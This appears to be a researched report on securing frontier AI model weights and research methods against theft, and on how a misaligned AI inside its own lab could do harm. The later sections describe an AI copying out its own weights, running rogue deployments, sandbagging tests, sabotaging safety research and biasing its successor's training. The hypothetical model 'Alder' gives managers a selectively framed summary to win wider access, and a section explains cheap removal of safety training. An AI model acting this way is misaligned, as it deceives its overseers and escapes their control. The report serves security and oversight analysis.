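| SL1 | OC1, amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, or mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Prompt software updates, a second check at login, access logs |
| SL2 | OC2, professionals making a moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
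| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Intelligence agencies and the best state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
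| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of targets to which the strongest states give priority | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

The layers are separate barriers, and each should still hold if another fails. Higher levels need more of them because a stronger attacker is more likely to know of a flaw the lab doesn't know about.

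RAND groups insiders and outside criminals together at SL3 because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. Some measures also work against both, since a hacker may pose as an employee. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level. RAND does not promise complete protection at any level. It says a system at SL4 can "likely" stop most routine state operations, but for SL5 it says only that somebody could plausibly claim the system stops most top-priority ones.

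The experts RAND consulted also agreed less about the highest security levels, which rest more on informed judgement than on measurement. They mostly accepted RAND's descriptions of SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought that the SL3 measures would already be enough against anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people a lab could safely allow to access its weights. Some put the limit in the low tens, while others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or unworkable.

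### What SL5 would demand

In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of what a lab would need to achieve it. It was written by members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that draws on security staff from the labs, government specialists and data centre companies. The standard is meant to protect against an attack comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

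The draft contains dozens of controls in ten families, limited to those that a lab must plan years in advance. The controls centre on a network with no outside connection. The machines on it that read the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single facility, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send requests to the model but cannot open the file that holds the weights.

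The buildings would resemble those where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, with shielding against stray radio signals that builders should include from the start. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else.

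The chips would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the computer around them or tampered with the hardware. Chipmakers have begun to offer confidential computing, which keeps data protected while a processor works on it, and RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as the next step. But Thiergart and colleagues note that the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the host computer's main processor, and that commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attacks. New chip features take years to develop, so a lab has to negotiate with manufacturers while they are still designing the chips.

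Staff would fall into five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring for those with more access to the weights. People in the most sensitive posts would also accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a determined state, and suggest that governments may have to help. They also count a misaligned AI that tries to copy out its own weights as a new kind of insider, but the first version of their proposal has no measures designed specifically for it.

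All this would slow a lab down. The enclaves may not have direct network links to one another, so the lab would have to move large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. That could rule out training a model across several sites at once. The public also cannot reach any part of the isolated network, so a lab could not use it to serve customers over the internet.

That sacrifice would be smaller for a lab close to automating its own AI research, which is the kind of lab the draft is mainly about. Such a lab would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could keep that model isolated and sell a less dangerous one.

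### A cap on the data that leaves

SL4 and SL5 both include a hardware limit on how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored. The limit works even if nobody has noticed the thief, since it slows down every transfer, including those that look legitimate. The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the daily cap:

time = size of the weights / data allowed out per day.

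Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the lab caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights out would take at least 100 days, or 10 days for a file a tenth the size. To go that fast, a thief would have to use the entire allowance, which would crowd out the lab's own traffic and probably attract attention. A thief who used only a tenth of the allowance would need 1,000 days to copy the full terabyte.

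The delay gives the lab time to notice the theft, and the stolen model loses value in the meantime. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by about four months. If a thief started on the day of a model's release and needed 100 days, a free download might roughly match the stolen model a few weeks later, whereas a thief who needed only 10 days would keep nearly all of the lead. The size of the weights therefore matters a great deal, and research from January 2026 found that they can be compressed more than such caps allow for.

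The cap also has to leave room for the model's legitimate output. At six bytes a word, 10 gigabytes hold about 1.7 billion words of plain text, which is plenty for most research teams. But a chatbot that sent 1,000 words a day to each of 100 million users would need 600 gigabytes a day, and a cap that high would let the full terabyte out in under two days.

Thiergart and colleagues note that a cap on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where it isn't, the lab needs other controls. They suggest keeping outputs small, for example by sending out a model's answers without its reasoning.

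RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits on network traffic. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. They may have been picturing different systems, since a cap that barely affects an internal research model could severely disrupt a popular chatbot. The limits also don't stop somebody from carrying a drive out of the building, so their value depends on the guards and checks around the machines.

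### Where labs stand

Labs do not publish which security level they have reached, so outsiders can only estimate. In May 2025 Thiergart thought that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving firmly towards SL3. She thought a few very advanced labs might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. If she was right, most leading labs could then keep out opportunistic professionals, but could not yet count on stopping a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee, let alone a state. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to the labs regularly, so she was better informed than most, but this was one person's estimate and is now a year and a half old.

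According to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a November 2026 Reuters story in The Indian Express, some OpenAI staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could study projects unrelated to their own work.

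OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, does not keep its model weights in the shared store, and holds much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. One person familiar with the matter said that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached internal systems, including the shared code store. They reported this to OpenAI, which took steps to prevent similar attacks. OpenAI says the store holds no weights. If so, the break-in does not show that a thief could have taken a model. But the researchers had far fewer resources than a state, and they had help from one of Anthropic's AI models. RAND defined its classes of attacker before such help was available, so a few people may now be able to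 carry out operations that once needed a large group.

### Why critics doubt that labs will reach SL5 in time

The critics' main worry is that labs will build AI worth a state's best efforts to steal before they can protect it from a state. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that scrutinises AI companies, reviewed the safety policies that labs had in 2025 and found plans for only SL3 or SL4, even for very powerful systems:

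- Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL4 for AI that had largely replaced people in AI research, but it stressed that this was only a recommendation.
- OpenAI described security measures that looked to the reviewer like SL2 or slightly better, and had yet to define a stricter standard for more dangerous models.
- Anthropic said that it was well protected against most attackers. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted it, as well as some of its own insiders. It promised protection against states at a later stage but had not yet specified the measures.

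The labs have since revised these policies, so the details are out of date, but the reasons for doubt still apply. SL5 would slow development, and a lab that adopted it alone would fall behind its rivals. If the labs agreed to adopt it together, each would suspect the others of cutting corners, because a lab cannot easily prove how secure it is.

In his 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, adds that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm that theft or sabotage of its AI systems could cause. Even a company that guards its trade secrets carefully therefore has too little reason to pay for full protection. Nevo thought the United States was years away from being able to defend these systems against hostile states, and he called for government-owned data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars.

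A lab cannot move to SL5 on short notice, because the buildings and chips take years. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within months of deciding to. According to the draft standard, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research.

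Nevo led the work that defined SL5, and Thiergart and the institute run the effort to achieve it, so these critics are all seeking support for a project they believe in. Their argument about lead times is still hard to dismiss, because it depends mainly on how long secure buildings and new chips take to build. The need for SL5 is more open to dispute, because some of RAND's own experts thought much weaker security would be enough.

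### The public record of thefts and leaks

Few thefts of weights are publicly known. In 2024 RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irretrievably. It cited the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama and the leak of a Mistral model, which the French company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. The Llama leak is weak evidence of how well a lab can resist a break-in, because Meta had already given the model to outside researchers.

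The best-known breach of 2026 involved unauthorised access to a model rather than theft of its weights. In April, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic feared hackers would misuse it. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that the company was looking into unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic had found no sign that the breach extended to its own systems. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says that the intruders reportedly asked the model only to do simple jobs such as building websites.

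People who use a model without permission are still using the lab's copy, so the lab can cut them off once it finds them. But the breach showed that people can get around a lab's restrictions on a dangerous model if the companies it works with have weaker ones.

Spies and hackers have also gone after other secrets. The Indian Express lists several cases:

- In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. The company said that the hacker had reached only internal message channels open to all staff.
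- In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.
- In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI venture.
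- Later that month a security start-up, Cathedral Systems, said that it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said that the data included some business contacts and a set of basic user account records.

None of these cases is publicly known to have involved model weights. But they show that attackers will take considerable risks to get the labs' secrets, and that both hackers and insiders have had some success.

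### What a thin record can show

A short list of known thefts could mean that few people have tried, that the defences have held, or that successful thieves have gone unnoticed. A theft can go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The most capable intruders also tend to stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. A lab that discovered a theft might keep it quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors.

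The lack of public reports is strong evidence against theft only if thefts tend to become public. Suppose thieves had stolen weights on five occasions. If each theft had a 70% chance of becoming public, the chance that all five would have stayed secret is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If each had only a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that all five would have stayed secret rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

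If criminals sold a stolen model or activists posted one online, the theft would probably become known. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that no such group has taken a leading lab's best model. It is much weaker evidence that no intelligence service has, because intelligence services have strong reasons to keep both the theft and their use of the model secret.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese AI companies do not have the weights of the leading American models. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on abilities extracted from American ones, partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A company that had the weights would have less need to do this. But a state could have stolen a model without sharing it with its own companies.

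The labs hold better evidence. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story by Alper from autumn 2026, reports that Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked about every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and how the companies defend against such theft. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing one advanced model, and that a hostile non-state group could use one to endanger all of humanity.

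None of the companies had responded to Reuters when the story appeared. Full answers would leave out any attempts the labs had failed to detect, but they would show how often attackers try and how close they get. That would be a far better guide to the danger than a count of publicly known thefts.

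## What could a thief do with stolen weights?

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, but still needs chips to run it and engineers to set it up. The weights file also leaves out much of the software that makes a model useful. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of an AI hacking agent that outperforms its underlying model because it has extra software for detecting flaws and enough computing power to try many attacks. A thief with only the weights of Alder, the imaginary model, would therefore get less out of it at first than the lab does, though good engineers could make up much of the difference by building their own tools.

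### Hardware for one copy and for thousands

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. If a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and each takes up one byte, the weights fill a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. An accelerator, a chip designed for AI work, might have 80 gigabytes of memory. One copy then needs

1,000 / 80 = 12.5, so 13 accelerators.

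Thirteen accelerators would leave very little memory for the text the model is working on. Servers often hold eight each, so a thief would more likely use two servers, or 16 accelerators. If each rented for $3 an hour, all 16 would cost about $1,150 a day, which a small criminal group could afford.

These round numbers are realistic. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* cites an estimate that it needs close to 1.5 terabytes of memory, or about half a byte per parameter. The chipmaker AMD says one copy fits on eight of its accelerators, which have about 288 gigabytes of memory each.

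One copy of a model can work on many tasks at once, because the chips process requests in batches, but a leading lab runs many copies. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August 2026. If every 16 accelerators could run 50 agents, a thief would need 9,600 accelerators to match that number. They would cost nearly $700,000 a day, or about $250 million a year. That is more than the reported cost of training GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, though newer models cost more to train.

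Running costs also depend on how much computing a model does for each task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers the case where labs improve their models mainly by letting them compute for longer before answering. If each task took 100 times as much computing, the same chips could run only 1% as many copies. To use the model as widely as the leading labs use theirs, a thief would then have to pay much more to run it than the lab had paid to train it.

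Some harms require running only a few copies of the model. A terrorist group could get guidance on making a pathogen from one copy, and would probably find materials and laboratory work a bigger obstacle than chips. Hacking a single company might take a few copies. Attacking thousands of organisations at once, or reading everything a population writes, would take many more because the work grows with the number of targets.

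Large-scale AI research needs thousands of agents and chips for their experiments. A population of AI systems that could hold out against governments, as Karnofsky imagines, would need more computing power than almost any thief owns. But it could start small if the first copies could take over other people's machines.

### Removing the safeguards

Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this by training the model on examples of such requests paired with helpful answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early case in which researchers removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for under $200 of computing power. Another team needed only about a hundred examples. Even if the process cost a thousand times as much for a model like Alder, $200,000 would be a small fraction of the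 cost of training such a model. A thief who stole one of the "helpful-only" versions that labs keep for internal use could skip this step.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining, ideally so that removing them would cost almost as much as training the model again. The results so far are poor. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), methods meant to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge tend to hide it instead of erasing it. Training on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art versions of these methods. Even complete erasure may not be enough, because a capable model can use information it is given. If a lab had erased Alder's knowledge of virology, a thief could paste a virology textbook into the prompt.

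A stolen copy could also help attackers get past the safeguards on the original. Bengio and colleagues note that people may use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe because their providers monitor them. A stolen copy would work even better, because it has the same weights as the model the lab's customers use.

The lab also could not oversee how a stolen copy was used. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. If a thief ran a stolen copy, the lab could not see the requests, ban the account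 or switch the model off.

### Criminals, companies and states

A criminal or terrorist group would probably have the most trouble finding hardware, but it could run the model on hacked corporate cloud accounts. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who break into these accounts and run AI models at the victim's expense. Some ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and some bills reached $1 million before the criminals lost access. At the rental price assumed above, $100,000 would cover the hardware to run nearly 90 copies of a trillion-parameter model for a day.

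In the main cases that Help Net Security describes, the criminals used stolen keys to reach models that other companies were running, so they lost access to the models when they lost the keys. A group with its own copy of the weights would lose only the chips when it was shut out of a victim's account, and it could start again in another victim's account. Ninety copies that keep getting interrupted would be a poor basis for a research programme, but they would be enough for harms that need only a few, including help with a pathogen.

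*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for national security policy, treats terrorists and small pariah states as a separate problem from great powers. The threat of sabotage might deter a great power from a reckless AI project. Against terrorists, the paper recommends keeping both the weights and the most advanced chips out of reach.

Such groups are also the least able to steal from a well-protected lab, so they might have to get the weights from whoever stole them. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that some states might pay more than $100 million for a stolen model, but he doubts there is much of a market if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. If a thief published the weights, any terrorist group could get them for free.

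A rival company already has chips and engineers, so it could put a stolen model to work within days. Selling access to the model would be risky, because the original lab might recognise it. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* suggests that a lab could train its model to respond unusually to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any service it suspected. A cautious rival would therefore keep the stolen model internal and use it to write code or help build its own model.

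A state can afford many chips and has practice at keeping secrets, so it could try to cause any of the harms described above. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that China would especially want models that American labs have not released, including those that do AI research, and would probably use them for military purposes. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A state that had stolen the model at the start of that period could have used it to find software flaws before most of the software's makers knew that such a model existed.

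### Harm that the thief does not intend

A company or state that stole a misaligned model could also cause a catastrophe by accident. It would want to use the model for serious work such as writing software, running networks and developing better AI, and would have to give it wide access. It would also know less about the model than the lab that trained it, as was true of the foreign service that stole Alder.

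A thief could weaken a stolen model's safety behaviour by accident. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites research which found that further training can do this even when the training examples are harmless. A company that retrained a stolen model on its own code, for example, might remove restraints it would have preferred to keep.

Testing might not reveal the problem. Banerjee's passphrase works because a model can behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and a thief is unlikely to guess the trigger. A tendency that training produced by accident could stay hidden in the same way. If the thief used the model to develop a successor, the problem could spread to it. Delaney and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could corrupt the training data, tests or code for the next generation.

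A state that steals a model from a hostile country might suspect a trap and keep the model on an isolated network. But isolation makes the model less useful, and a state that steals a model to catch up is probably in a hurry. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state. If a lab learned that someone had stolen a model it knew to be misaligned, it might therefore have good reason to warn the thief.

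### How stolen weights lose value

A stolen model stays as capable as it was on the day of the theft, while everyone else's models improve. Ord treats the value of stolen weights as the cost of training an equally capable model, which had been falling about fourfold a year as methods improved and chips became cheaper. If a model would cost $100 million to reproduce at the time of the theft, then t years later it would cost

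$100 million / 4ᵗ.

That is $25 million after one year and about $6 million after two.

Free models further reduce the value of stolen weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 is within one generation of the best American models by independent measures, and that anyone has been able to download it since 27 July 2026. By then, a spy who had stolen an American model of the previous generation would have had little advantage over someone who downloaded Kimi K3 for free.

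A thief's advantage over other people shrinks over time. That advantage matters a great deal to a company that wants to compete, but much less to a terrorist. A model that can guide somebody through making a pathogen will still be able to do so in two years. Better models elsewhere help the victims only if someone has used them to build defences, which takes longer for diseases than for software.

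Stolen weights could keep their value, or even gain value, if the model can speed up AI research, because the thief would use it to build a successor. Suppose a company is 8 months behind a lab whose new model doubles the speed of research for whoever has it. A year later, the lab has made 24 months of progress at the old speed and the company has made 12, so the gap has grown from 8 months to 20. If the company had stolen the model on the first day, it would have caught up at once, and with as many chips as the lab, it would have kept up. The theft would have saved it 8 months at first and 20 by the end of the year.

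The company would fall behind again if it had fewer chips, because AI research takes computing power as well as ideas. The example also assumes that the model can double the speed of research.

Ord describes one way a model could help improve itself. Developers give it far more computing power than usual for each problem, so that it finds better answers. They then train a new version to produce those answers directly, and repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, learned the board game Go this way. It played 25,000 games against itself, using a search through possible moves to improve on its first choice of move. Developers then trained the next version to predict the moves that the search had favoured. Ord thinks the same approach might lead to explosive growth in the abilities of general models, but this is much less certain than its success in Go. The approach is easiest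 to apply in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

A stolen model that speeds up research might also have no free substitute. Delaney and colleagues expect labs to become more reluctant to release such models, for fear of helping competitors.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, gives a company some of the benefits of stealing the weights without access to them. Many developers distill their own models, for example to make a cheaper version of a large one.

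In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American labs' models without permission. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies said that Moonshot AI had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that distillation had greatly shortened the companies' development times and lowered their costs.

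The companies allegedly got around the labs' regional restrictions by sending requests through intermediaries known as "transfer stations" and spread the requests over several providers to avoid detection. The agencies recommended that labs look for signs such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* adds that labs could limit how much reasoning a suspected account receives, or quietly switch it to a less capable model.

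China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation baseless the next day, in a statement that National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) translates in full. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that American companies extensively distil Chinese models. It accused the United States of double standards and of trying to monopolise computing power, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

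The ministry did not answer the claims about particular companies and models, and in much of its statement it defends the practice instead of denying it. But at least one detail in the American account is odd, because the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and DeepSeek had released the original R1 early that year, so the agencies may have meant later versions. It is also hard to tell from their account how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation and how much from the companies' own research.

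A company that distils a model gets a model of its own, which it can sell openly and keep improving. It does not need to break into a network or recruit a spy. But it can learn only from models it can use as a customer, with their refusals in place, and the lab can block its accounts or degrade the answers. A thief with the weights has the original model and can ask it anything.

### Stealing research methods

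Labs also have to protect their research methods. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include new model designs, ways to select training data, and methods for getting more out of a finished model. With better methods, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023.

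According to the report, stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately, while a stolen insight gives a "generative advantage" that can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make the model more helpful. A thief who stole the method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they later trained. They would have needed chips, data and skilled researchers, which most criminal groups lack.

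Insights are harder to guard than weights, because an employee can give away an important idea at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 methods of attack with the help of 20 experts. Most come from RAND's earlier list for weights, but six are new, including looking over an employee's shoulder, coaxing information out of staff and exploiting what former employees know. The experts worried most about spies and careless talk, and thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords or a former employee's knowledge.

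The report sets out five security levels for insights, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Each level adds further protections to those for weights at the same level. The two lowest are mostly ordinary good practice. At level 3, a lab divides its research into compartments so that staff see only what their work requires. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, remote work on the protected insights ends, and staff might have to live on site. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, so these rules could slow the lab's work considerably.

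| What someone takes | What they gain | What they still need | What limits its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The original model, possibly unreleased, outside the lab's control | Chips to run it and engineers | Newer models overtake it, unless it speeds up research |
| Answers, through distillation | Some of the model's abilities in a model of their own | A model to train, chips and long access to the original | The lab chooses what customers can reach, and can block them or alter the answers |
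| Algorithmic insights | Methods that can improve many future models | Chips, data and researchers | Other developers may find or publish the same methods |

A terrorist group would gain most from the weights themselves, since it has no research programme to improve. A state or a large company could also use the lab's methods and distil its models, which means training another model on their outputs. Stolen weights would help with both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, and a thief could distil a stolen model in private, without needing an account that the lab could block.

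## How could a misaligned AI do harm from inside the lab that built it?

An AI agent that works for a lab is already inside and running on the lab's own chips, whereas a thief has to get in, carry the weights out and find chips to run them on. If the agent is misaligned, it could copy its own weights out of the lab, as Alder did. It could also do lasting harm without leaving, by sabotaging safety research, passing its faults on to the next model or slanting the advice it gives to staff.

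### What an AI inside a lab can reach

A lab's staff use a new model before the public does. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Such periods have since become shorter, but a model can do a lot of work in a few weeks, before many outsiders have examined it. The lab is still learning what the model can do during this time, so a dangerous tendency that shows only on long tasks may first appear while the model is editing the lab's code.

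The harm a misaligned model can do also depends on its job. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the "privileged tasks" that shape a lab's research and systems. These include AI research and engineering, safety research, producing training data, evaluating models and maintaining the infrastructure for this work. The paper counts every model that does such tasks, even if the public can use it too. A misaligned version of Claude can do little to Anthropic's next model while helping a customer plan a holiday, but it could do a lot of damage if Anthropic had it prepare the training data.

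For these jobs an agent needs much the same access as an employee. Thousands of agents may be copies of one model, so a harmful tendency in one is likely to be present in all of them, whereas employees differ in character and loyalty. But the lab has powers over its agents that no employer has over staff. It can record everything they write, test copies in thousands of invented situations, and retrain a model that misbehaves.

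Delaney and colleagues divide the danger into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the abilities a model would need to cause harm. Motive is any tendency to use those abilities to cause harm, and it is the hardest of the three for labs to measure. Opportunity comes from the model's access and from gaps in oversight. Labs increase the means whenever they train a better model, and the opportunity whenever they give agents new permissions.

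### Running without permission and copying out the weights

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) draw on a workshop with 20 participants to describe how a rogue deployment might arise inside a lab. A lab gives an agent computing power for experiments. The agent uses some of it for work nobody asked for, such as looking for unknown software flaws or preparing to copy itself elsewhere, and this continues because no one knows about it. An agent might also compromise the lab's servers, so that staff no longer know what code they are running. Clymer and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that concealed its code from Iranian scientists.

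A small rogue deployment would cost little by a lab's standards. On the assumptions used earlier for a stolen model, 50 agents need 16 accelerators, which rent for about $1,150 a day. They would add less than 0.2% to a workforce of 30,000 agents. But 50 agents could not take over a lab, and the lab could switch them off once it found them. To threaten mass death or a permanent loss of human control, they would have to either multiply, which would make them easier to notice, or find something harmful to do that takes little computing power, such as weakening the controls on the lab's other agents.

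To copy its weights out, an agent would have to reach the file, move it past any limits on outgoing data and get it running on somebody else's machines. A hardware cap on outgoing data would slow an AI as much as a spy. Clymer and colleagues suggest that escaped agents might become extremely dangerous only after improving themselves for months or years. Like human thieves, they would need hardware to run the model, but without a state's budget they would have to use whatever chips they could rent or hijack. Meanwhile, the labs' own models would also improve. An AI with long-term aims might therefore gain more by staying in the lab, where it has the best hardware and helps to build its successors.

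### Weakening safety research and shaping the next model

Labs decide how far to trust a model based partly on tests and research that their models help with. AI agents already do some of the research meant to keep AI safe. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 12% of the computing power behind Anthropic's AI-driven research, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

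Clymer and colleagues describe how a misaligned agent could undermine that research by falsifying the results of an important experiment or introducing bugs that delay it. If a lab uses one model to judge another, the judge could fail to report harmful behaviour. Delaney and colleagues add "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. The harm comes later, if managers rely on the reassuring results and give a dangerous model more access.

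Sabotage of this kind is hard to distinguish from ordinary failure. If a safety project produces nothing after three months, the idea may have been bad, the work may have been careless, or an agent may have sabotaged it. A lab could have people or a different model repeat the project, but a lab racing its competitors will seldom want to spend resources on that. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand and rely on models for tasks that affect the integrity of tests.

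Agents also help train the next model by writing and filtering its training data and supplying some of its rewards. An agent with a hidden aim could choose examples and rewards that favour that aim. The next model would learn the same aim, and the training run would look successful to staff.

A model could also pass on a fault without planning to. Alder tends to gather computing power, so it might give high marks to any plan that reserves extra machines. If the lab had Alder grade its successor's practice tasks, the successor would learn to make such plans. Alder wouldn't have hidden anything, and a person who checked a few of the marks might well agree with them.

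### Influence on staff and decisions

Imagine that Alder's managers ask it to summarise 200 test results before they decide whether to give it access to more systems. It starts with the 190 that went well, then mentions the other ten accurately but briefly, as matters for further study. The managers approve the wider access. Every statement in the summary is true, and Alder used only the files the managers had given it, so a security team that looked for a break-in would find none.

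An AI could have the same kind of influence through a research plan, a code review or a list of options. Pistillo and colleagues cite economic research on organisations which found that people with the authority to approve a proposal tend to follow the recommendation of those who prepared it. They also cite a trial, published by Anthropic in 2026, in which each participant worked with an AI agent that had secret instructions to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time.

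The agents' effect depends on how often people would have chosen those options anyway. If they would have done so half the time, the agents added 36 percentage points, but if it was 80% of the time, the agents added only six. The trial also tested what agents can do when told to push certain options, so it isn't evidence that they would do so on their own. And a lab's staff may work with the same agent for months, which gives them more chance than the trial's participants had to learn where its advice goes wrong.

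The staff can learn this most easily when results come quickly. If Alder recommends a poor way to speed up training, they may find out within days. If it advises that a model is safe enough for wider use, they may not discover the mistake until something goes badly wrong. Many decisions that affect the risk of extreme harm are like the second one.

Improper influence is also hard to distinguish from good advice. Staff consult an AI because they want it to change their minds when it has better information, so a good adviser will sway many decisions too. Advice is dangerous when it serves an aim the staff don't know about, or leans the same way in thousands of conversations. Human advisers' biases often offset one another, but a manager who asks a second AI agent for its opinion may be consulting another copy of the same model, which could share the first one's bias.

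METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 mentions "indirect undermining of human control" but excludes it from its scope. The phrase fits a lab where people still have the formal power to make decisions but an AI increasingly shapes them. This can happen without an unauthorised agent or a security breach, so METR's findings on rogue deployments are little help in judging the danger.

### How far labs have handed over their research

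Pistillo and colleagues argue that these dangers grow as labs delegate more of their work to AI agents, a process they call handoff and divide into execution, review and decisions. Labs keep giving their agents more to do even though they cannot verify that the agents are aligned, so there is a significant chance that a lab will one day unknowingly put a misaligned agent in charge of its research.

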